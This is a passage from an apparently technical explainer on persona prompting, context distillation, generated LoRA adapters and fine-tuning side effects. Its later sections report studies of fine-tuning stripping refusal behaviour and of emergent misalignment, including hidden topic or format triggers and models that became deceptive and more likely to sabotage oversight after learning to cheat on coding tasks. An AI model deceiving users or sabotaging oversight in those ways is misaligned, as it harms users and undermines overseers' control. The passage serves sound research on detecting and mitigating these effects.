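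Training can also complement prompting by making a model better at playing whatever character the prompt describes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose users write their own character instructions. It reports that over several rounds of training, the share of violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in mildly hostile test conversations.

Developers can also adjust how strongly a prompt affects the output. The contrastive decoding method described earlier runs the model with two system prompts and amplifies the difference between the results by a factor α. Dong and colleagues found that values of 0.5 to 1 worked best for formatting rules, while behavior that conflicts with being a helpful assistant needed values of 1 to 2. When Qwen 2.5 14B was prompted to write like people of various ages, its text missed the target reading level by an average of 3.4 school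 grades, which fell to 1.8 with α at 2.

The method also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Five versions of the same instructions gave Qwen 2.5 7B scores between 57% and 64% on a test of following instructions, and between 65% and 69% with α at 1. But the method needs about twice as much computing per answer and access to the model's logits. High values of α can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. When Llama 3.1 8B played a strong student, its mathematics score fell from 83.5% to 65.5% with α at 2.

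Choosing a better contrast can avoid some of this damage. Dong and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in one field only and set α to 2:

| Second system prompt | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 44% | 81% | 30% |
| Assistant that answers everything | 97% | 55% | 4% |

Explicitly describing the unwanted behavior kept the assistant useful for its intended job but gave almost no protection against users who disguised their questions. This approach is therefore better suited to adjusting tone than to enforcing a rule.

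Steering vectors and LoRA adapters, like prompts, have adjustable strength. Software can multiply the vector or the adapter's correction by any factor while the model runs, provided the developer hasn't merged the adapter into the weights. Both methods still require new data for a persona that nobody has trained, whereas prompting needs only a new description.

### What small open models can show

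Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Such models are useful for comparing methods because researchers can prompt, steer and train the same weights, which outsiders usually can't do with frontier models. The experiments show that training can change a model's default persona and that this differs from describing a persona in a prompt, but not how large the difference would be in a frontier model.

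Prompting could work better on newer, more capable models. Its AxBench score rose by half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while LoRA's fell slightly. Current frontier models are far better at following instructions than either of these, and some companies train their models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. A newer model might keep following a system prompt that Llama 3.1 8B drops after one objection.

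Larger models aren't always better at playing a role, however. When Dong and colleagues asked models to play a weak student, Qwen 2.5 32B still solved 94.5% of the problems, slightly more than the 14B version, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 43%. Training can matter more than size, so results may not carry over even between models of the same size.

Researchers have used these methods on larger models too. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* applies the DPO stage of Maiya and colleagues' recipe to GPT-4.1. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* uses steering to keep models with 27 to 70 billion weights close to their default character. Neither result settles whether, on a frontier model, a trained persona would resist users' requests to drop it better than a well-prompted one. A developer can easily test the prompted persona by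 inserting requests to drop the role into a few hundred real tickets and counting how often the tone changes when it shouldn't.

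## Training a model to act as if a prompt were present

A developer who has a prompt that works can also move its effect into the weights. In context distillation, a teacher model gets the prompt and a question, a student model gets only the question, and training brings the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The two often start as copies of the same model. With c for the developer's prompt, as before, the aim is to find new weights θ′ for which

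p(y | x; θ′) ≈ p(y | c, x; θ)

For the help desk, the teacher would get the full system prompt and a ticket, while the student would get only the ticket. The firm needs old tickets but no labels or approved replies, because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The DPO stage of character training uses the same idea, with a persona's constitution as the prompt.

### Origins

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It took up space in the model's limited context window and required extra computation for every answer.

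Training a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting it. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If a developer fine-tunes the model on that list, it assigns such lists a higher probability, but it doesn't start its next answer with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model on ordinary text to match the probabilities it had assigned when the prompt preceded that text. The resulting distilled model was about as good as the prompted one at avoiding toxic text. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality.

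Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes saving memory by keeping only the teacher's 50 most likely tokens at each position.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions. Their teacher got a task description with four examples, while the student got only the input. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with a reference answer. The student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, and processed one-eleventh as many tokens. The teacher can also write out its reasoning while the student learns to give only the final answer, which worked for adding eight-digit numbers. With eight examples of turning questions into database queries, distilling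 a prompt containing them beat training on them directly by 9%.

### Learning from the teacher's answers or the student's

Early context distillation was off-policy, meaning the student trained on text it hadn't generated, such as the teacher's answers. It minimized the forward KL divergence, D(teacher ‖ student). In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers, and training minimizes the reverse divergence, D(student ‖ teacher).

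The two divergences favor different students when none can copy the teacher exactly. Take a ticket that says only "The drawing program won't open", which could be about a log-in or an installation. Suppose the teacher chooses each category half the time and nearly always adds the matching reply. Suppose also that the student can't link the reply to the category, so it chooses them independently. Here are two such students:

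| Answer | Teacher | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Access" with a reply about log-ins | 49% | 25% | 96.04% |
| "Administrative rights" with a reply about installation | 49% | 25% | 0.04% |
| A category with the wrong reply | 2% | 50% | 3.92% |
| D(teacher ‖ student) | | 0.60 | 3.14 |
| D(student ‖ teacher) | | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Forward KL favors student 1, which covers both of the teacher's likely answers but mismatches category and reply half the time. Reverse KL favors student 2, which is almost always coherent but almost never uses one of the categories, even though the teacher gives it the same probability as the other. Both divergences are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student is smaller than the teacher or training is short.

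It also matters whether the student trains on the teacher's answers or its own. In use, a model continues from its own earlier tokens. Training only on the teacher's answers gives the student no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. In on-policy training, the student writes the answers, so the training includes its mistakes and the teacher's corrections.

### On-policy context distillation

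Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use this loss for an answer of m tokens:

loss = (1 / m) × Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ′) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ) )

The dot stands for every possible next token, and the sum runs over all positions t in the answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of questions without the prompt.
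2. The teacher gets the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The training program computes the divergence at each position, using the student's 256 most likely tokens, and averages the results.
4. It changes the student's weights to lower this average.

Suppose the student starts a help-desk reply with "Hello" 90% of the time and "CATEGORY" 10% of the time, while the prompted teacher does so 1% and 99% of the time. The divergence at that position is 3.82, and it falls to 0.04 once the student's probabilities reach 5% and 95%. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole attempt.

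Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that another project had optimized. One told the model to answer medical questions carefully and explain its reasoning. The other gave five guidelines for judging whether a text was offensive or hateful, including the answer format. Training ran for 50 steps with 128 questions per step, and each test had 500 questions.

| Task and model | Without prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
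|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Safety, Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models outscored the prompted model they were copying, even when trained off-policy. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar result in their other experiments to the student training on questions that the original model never received. Those questions don't come with correct answers, but training on thousands of them can still help. If the teacher tends towards the right answer and its mistakes vary from question to question, the student may learn the tendency without copying every mistake. It may also learn to use the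 required format more reliably.

Part of the trained models' lead over the prompted model probably comes from how the results were selected. A copy of the student was saved every two steps, and the reported score averages the test scores of the best three copies. The prompted model had only one version, so it couldn't benefit from this selection.

The teacher should stay fixed during training. Qwen 2.5 3B reached 50.0% accuracy on medical questions when Ye and colleagues updated the teacher along with the student, and 56.8% when they kept the teacher frozen. A larger teacher can also help a smaller student. Smaller Qwen3 models could get worse when their prompts included lessons that Qwen3 8B had written about mathematics problems. Distilling from the 8B model with those lessons in its own prompt improved them.

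To check for side effects, Ye and colleagues used IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. They report it only for mathematics and two grid games, where the distilled prompt was a list of lessons from earlier attempts:

| Model and task | Before training | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 81.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Frozen Lake | 67.3% | 65.4% | 66.7% |
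| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

On-policy training did slightly less damage each time, but only the smallest model showed a difference of more than half a point.

### When the distilled prompt comes back

A firm might distill its system prompt and then leave the old prompt in the software by mistake. That should be harmless if the model has already learned everything in it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that it often isn't. They repeated the medical and safety experiments with prompts optimized for each model, and added games and mathematics. These are the medical results, with accuracy without the prompt first and with it second:

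| Model | Before training | After on-policy distillation | After distillation with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8%, 79.2% | 77.1%, 75.0% | 78.0%, 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0%, 73.2% | 74.8%, 65.3% | 74.7%, 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4%, 61.4% | 58.9%, 63.8% | 62.5%, 61.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2%, 71.4% | 69.3%, 70.4% | 69.9%, 70.7% |

For Llama 3.2 3B, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and turned 15.7% of the right answers into wrong ones. Of the 14 combinations of model and task, eight had both lower accuracy and a high share of overturned answers. The other six either still benefited from the prompt or hardly changed. In the games, the models chose their moves partly at random, so some wins would have become losses on a second try anyway, which makes win rates a better measure there. In one version of Frozen Lake, the win rate fell from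 63.8% without the prompt to 52.6% with it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which controls only what the student does without the prompt. Their remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a second term:

β × D(student without prompt ‖ student with prompt)

Training holds the first distribution fixed and moves only the second towards it. It adds one extra run of the model over each answer. The remedy reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

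Anchoring can hurt performance when a distilled model still benefits from its prompt. Given the prompt, a small model trained by a larger one won 86.5% of Frozen Lake games after ordinary distillation, but only 70.1% after training with anchoring. All the results come from a single training run per setting.

In these experiments, only one of the eight distilled models outscored its prompted original, which casts doubt on the idea that a student usually does. Across the eight medical and safety combinations, the original models averaged 66.2% without the prompt and 74.1% with it. The distilled models averaged 72.6% without it, keeping about four fifths of the benefit. Wang and colleagues averaged the last three saved copies of each model instead of the best three, and their medical prompts helped the untrained models more. Developers should therefore expect distillation to nearly match a good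 prompt rather than improve on it.

### Adapters generated from a task description

Ordinary distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, can avoid this. After one training run on many tasks or documents, it can produce a LoRA adapter for a new one in a single pass.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, built one that starts from a task description. A separate model converts the description into a vector. The hypernetwork takes this vector, along with others that identify the layers to adapt, and outputs the adapter's A and B matrices. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* describes how they trained it on 479 tasks with known answers and tested it on Mistral 7B:

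| Method | Average accuracy on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8% |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7% |

The generated adapter beat the same kind of description in the prompt by 7.1 percentage points. The single adapter used for every test got most of that gain, and generating one for each task added only 1.4 points, so the advantage came mainly from the training tasks. On eight of the tests, adapters trained on the task itself scored 75.8%, compared with 73.9% for the generated adapters. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* adds that vague descriptions lower accuracy and that the method does worse on tasks unlike those in its training. Vague descriptions weaken prompts too, but prompting doesn't depend on which tasks a hypernetwork's makers chose.

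### Adapters generated from a document

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters from documents instead. The language model reads the document, and a hypernetwork converts the model's internal states into a rank-8 adapter. For long documents, the hypernetwork makes one adapter per section and joins them, so three sections give rank 24. Training uses the same loss as context distillation but updates the hypernetwork's weights, not the language model's. The hypernetwork learns to generate adapters that make the language model answer as if the document were in its prompt.

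On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Gemma 2 2B with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in the prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary distillation took over 100 seconds per passage because it had to generate questions and then train on them. On 100 of the test cases, ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions per passage took more than ten minutes and reached 65.0% of the prompted score, while the generated adapter reached 86.6%. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to score higher than the generated adapter when it uses hundreds or thousands of questions.

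A later test gave less favorable results. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced CLIK, a hypernetwork that generates all the layers' matrices together so that they fit one another. They compared it on Qwen3 4B with their own retrained versions of Doc-to-LoRA and another hypernetwork, SHINE. In this test, F1 falls when an answer omits words from the reference answer or adds others.

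| Test | No document | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK | Document in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of questions | 16.8 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| Made-up facts recalled | 1.3% | 44.9% | 54.6% | 67.4% | 91.4% |
| Document followed when it contradicts a well-known fact | 0% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 56.1% | 84.7% |

Doc-to-LoRA's F1 is lower than with no document, although the adapter clearly contains information from the document. On SQuAD, its answers included 79% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 90% when the passage was in the prompt. But only 20% of the words in its answers were in the reference answers, compared with 67% for the prompted model. The model had been told to output only the answer, so the adapter seems to have weakened the model's ability to follow that instruction.

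The last row matters most to a firm that uses ordinary words in unusual ways. If "Storage" means a warehouse in the firm's documents, the model may still use the common meaning even with the best of these adapters. Putting the document in the prompt is much more reliable.

### Speed, readability and edits

A distilled system prompt no longer takes up input space or computation, and users can't trick the model into copying out text that isn't there. For generated adapters, the gain in speed depends on the alternative. Software can read a document once, cache the model's internal results and reuse them for later questions. Zhong and colleagues measured this for documents of 2,048 tokens:

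| Method | Average F1 | One-time preparation | Wait for each further question | Memory per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in prompt, with cache | 50.4 | 182 ms | 3.7 ms | 288 MiB |
| Document in prompt, with compressed cache | 39.4 | 183 ms | 186 ms | 36 MiB |
| Document shortened to a quarter | 32.9 | 25 ms | 46 ms | under 0.01 MiB |
| CLIK adapter | 30.0 | 427 ms | 3.5 ms | 40.5 MiB |

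The adapter takes longer to prepare than the cache and then saves almost no waiting time. But it uses less memory, so one machine can write answers about 60% faster when 32 users ask about 32 different documents. Shortening the document keeps more accuracy, though each question then takes longer to answer. Storing an adapter per document can also become impractical as documents accumulate. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Latent Merger* by combining several documents into one adapter of fixed size.

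The main disadvantage of distilling a prompt into a model's weights is that nobody can read the rules there. If a distilled help-desk model promises a repair by Friday, the developer can't look up whether it learned the rule against promises about timing. The developer has to test the model to find out, because the original prompt only shows what the teacher model was told.

Edits are slower too, because each one needs another training run. Snell and colleagues showed that a second distillation can overwrite the first. They trained a model to link numbers to tasks, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. The retrained model performed the newly assigned task correctly 70% of the time, compared with 81% for the prompted teacher. The method worked properly only when each number appeared with inputs from all the tasks. Otherwise, the model learned to choose the task from the type of input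 and ignored the number.

Hypernetworks could make edits quick again, because developers can store and edit the adapters as text and generate the weights only when needed (*vSFT*, 2026). But the developer has to generate each new adapter from the full text. When Zhong and colleagues tried to update an existing adapter with each new turn of a conversation, average F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2, though they hadn't trained CLIK to do this.

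For the help desk, distilling the prompt makes sense only once the prompt has stopped changing and the firm handles enough tickets for the prompt's length to matter. The firm should keep the prompt and the training tickets so that it can correct the prompt and distill again from the original model. Distillation also copies the prompt's mistakes. If the prompt defines "Internal Project" badly, the student model learns that definition, and a few hundred correctly labelled tickets would be better training data than the teacher's answers.

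## Side effects of fine-tuning outside the task

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning also changes a model's behavior outside the task, including how it answers requests that it ought to refuse.

### Why a weight change spreads

The rank-1 adapter used earlier as an example shows how a change reaches other inputs. Its matrices were the column B = (2, 0, 1) and the row A = (1, 3, −1). With the scaling factor at 1, the adapter changes a layer's output for an input u by

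B × (A · u)

where A · u multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up. If a ticket gives the layer the input (0, 1, 0), A · u is 3 and the output changes by (6, 0, 3). If a question about cooking gives it (1, 1, 0), A · u is 4 and the output changes even more, although no recipe was in the training data. Only inputs for which A · u is zero, such as (1, 0, 1), stay the same.

The training loss is computed only on the training examples, so it doesn't discourage changes in the model's behavior on other inputs unless the developer adds other examples or a penalty term. When fine-tuning changes one layer's output, later layers may cancel or amplify the change, so developers have to measure side effects.

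### Forgetting

Forgetting is the most familiar side effect. LoRA usually causes less of it than full fine-tuning, but the training signal also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tested the language models on six sets of tasks unrelated to the training, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Since training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best trade-offs.

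Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on the old tasks as the models improved at the new one, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with marked drops on the old tasks. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so something else must have kept the models close to the original.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose a model answers a ticket correctly in a formal tone 30% of the time, correctly in a casual tone 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that scores only correctness moves the model towards answering correctly every time, with 75% of answers formal and 25% casual. D(new ‖ old) is then log(1 / 0.4), or 0.92, the lowest possible value for a model that is always right. If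 the firm's approved answers are all casual, supervised fine-tuning on them also leads towards a model that is always right, but with a divergence of log(1 / 0.1), or 2.30. Under simplifying conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores ends at the always-right model closest to the original.

They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones in images, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, and measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognizing clothes. D(old ‖ new), measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and D(new ‖ old) explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

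Shenfeld and colleagues found that a network forgot less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning when they trained it on the correct labels closest to its original output. In the chemistry task, training a model only on its own correct attempts preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. An off-policy method that also used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. These last two results contradict Lai and colleagues, who had attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to learning from mistakes.

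A help desk with labelled tickets can reduce drift by having the model attempt each ticket, training it on the correct attempts, and repeating with the updated model. Fast-slow training can also reduce drift, by leaving part of the learning to the prompt.

The evidence is weaker for language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old skills, and they haven't tested frontier models. An average score on broad tests can also hide the loss of one behavior.

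### Loss of safety behavior

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. They gave fine-tuned models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst rating on 31.8% of the requests. Mixing 500 safety examples into the training data lowered this to 19.7%, while 1,000 examples gave 22.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the answers more harmful.

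Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how often a model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests before and after training on Alpaca examples:

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
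| Llama 3.1 8B with extra refusal training | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The extra refusal training used about 10,000 examples, yet 100 harmless ones undid most of its effect.

The full fine-tuning results probably overstate the danger to a careful developer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Few firms would deploy a model that scores so close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA's low rates after 100 examples may also be misleading, because the adapters may not have learned much. Their learning rate was only four times the one used for full fine-tuning, while Schulman suggests about 15 times for such short runs.

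The most worrying result for a help desk came from Llama fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples. It gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. Their readouts of the intermediate layers still showed a signal for refusing, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Making the model begin its answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 refusal examples, without changing the weights. Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because that state almost directly determines the next token,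 so copying it would have this effect under most explanations.

An older explanation is that a few unusual examples shift the weights in a direction that opposes refusal. Choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least with refusal lowered Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 76.2% to 52.7%, so the choice of examples matters but doesn't explain the whole effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other candidates, including evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. That would be a problem for the help desk, whose training data teaches the model to begin every answer with a category and a courteous reply. The paper also proposes scoring each training example for risk, since harmless-looking examples pass ordinary content filters.

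The damage to safety is fairly easy to repair. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0% with 10 safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000. Most scores on general tests stayed about the same, but one model lost 10.6 percentage points in reading comprehension. A firm can therefore finish with a short round of safety training, then check that the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

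### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behavior that does not appear in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

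*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original study's misalignment rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. In a control from the original study, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Models trained on that version showed almost no broad misalignment in the standard tests. Since the code was the same, the broad misalignment must have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

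Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice didn't cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused it, so a model can become misaligned without copying text from a misaligned source.

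More realistic training data was less harmful. Answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. For a help desk, occasional mistakes in old tickets are therefore probably a smaller risk than consistently bad advice, such as always telling staff to turn off security software.

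LoRA doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* reports misalignment rates of up to 21.5% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after training a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix. Full fine-tuning reached up to 36% on the same model, while Gemma 3 12B needed three passes through the data to reach 10%.

Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nadaf's *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes research in which the rate for identical answers changed substantially with the judge and the threshold. Nadaf also warns that a single rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. In Nadaf's tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the harmless control, the reverse of the original finding.

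### Why a narrow fault spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of a bad character, and that strengthening it is an easy way to fit the training data. Wang and colleagues looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after training on bad advice, then tested the top 1,000 by steering. One of the most influential features responded to toxic characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

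Nadaf found a similar structure in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers as the words of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and recorded the differences in its internal state. Blocking the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment doesn't show whether blocking these directions would keep a learned fault from spreading.

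*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field only, but that becoming misaligned more generally is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow fine-tuning would have this broader effect.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that fine-tuning changes the model's whole persona. They measured how similar each test question was to the training data inside the original model, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Answers tended to be less malicious the further the question was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Rewriting bad advice as code with the same content also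 greatly reduced misalignment.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes noise, reported the best layer of each model, and used only questions that a model could plausibly answer maliciously. Still, the general pattern held in many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning helps predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

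The two explanations are partly compatible. Fine-tuning may strengthen a bad character that the model already represents, with a stronger effect on questions that resemble the training data. But Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single direction for all cases. The directions they extracted from models trained on medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

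### Faults that standard tests miss

A general test may miss a side effect of fine-tuning that is strongest on prompts resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

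The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless examples after the harmful fine-tuning reduces misalignment more than mixing them into it. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, as measured by the standard tests. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41% of its answers to questions in the code format were still misaligned. Activation steering is less effective. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the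 misaligned share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering the model towards honesty lowered it only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

A help desk should therefore ask its unrelated test questions both in plain form and inside the ticket format. Testing only the plain form could miss the setting where the fine-tuned model is most likely to misbehave.

### Inoculation prompting

A prompt used only during training can limit what a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on data with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when people use the model.

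In one simple test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

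The supervised loss helps to explain this. For a token with probability p, training pushes up that token's logit with a strength of 1 − p. If a Spanish opening is only 1% likely after an English question, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If the added prompt makes Spanish 98% likely, the push is 0.02. Capital letters are still unlikely with that prompt, so training changes the weights to produce them. Tan and colleagues propose this kind of explanation but consider it incomplete.

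Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. Training with a single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it for three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. A prompt that described the hidden errors in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters. The results explain why the security-course version of the insecure code did so little harm, since the users' requests already gave a reason for the bad code.

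The third dataset consisted of unusual artistic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it without inoculation caused some misalignment, a risk that checking the data for harmful content would not have revealed, because it contained none.

After inoculation, some prompts can still trigger the unwanted trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with inoculation, gave misaligned answers even when its system prompt was as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

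In another test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that can make it identify as Hitler when a question asks for a particular answer format. When asked for that format, the model identified as Hitler in 31% of answers after ordinary training, but almost never after training with an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. When the researchers added this prompt back during testing, the rate was close to 100%. In some models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the behavior. Results varied widely between training runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the behavior after training with a different inoculation prompt.

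Fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote itself can reduce misalignment outside the task. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. With self-written answers, prompts that were similar to the training prompt or opposite in meaning caused no misalignment. But training on self-written answers did little for Qwen3 32B.

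The method also depends on the prompt bringing out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to do this, perhaps because the original model refused, and it cites evidence that weaker prompts protect less. It proposes using adapters instead of prompts to bring out the trait. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't inoculate a model against misalignment learned from cheating on tasks.

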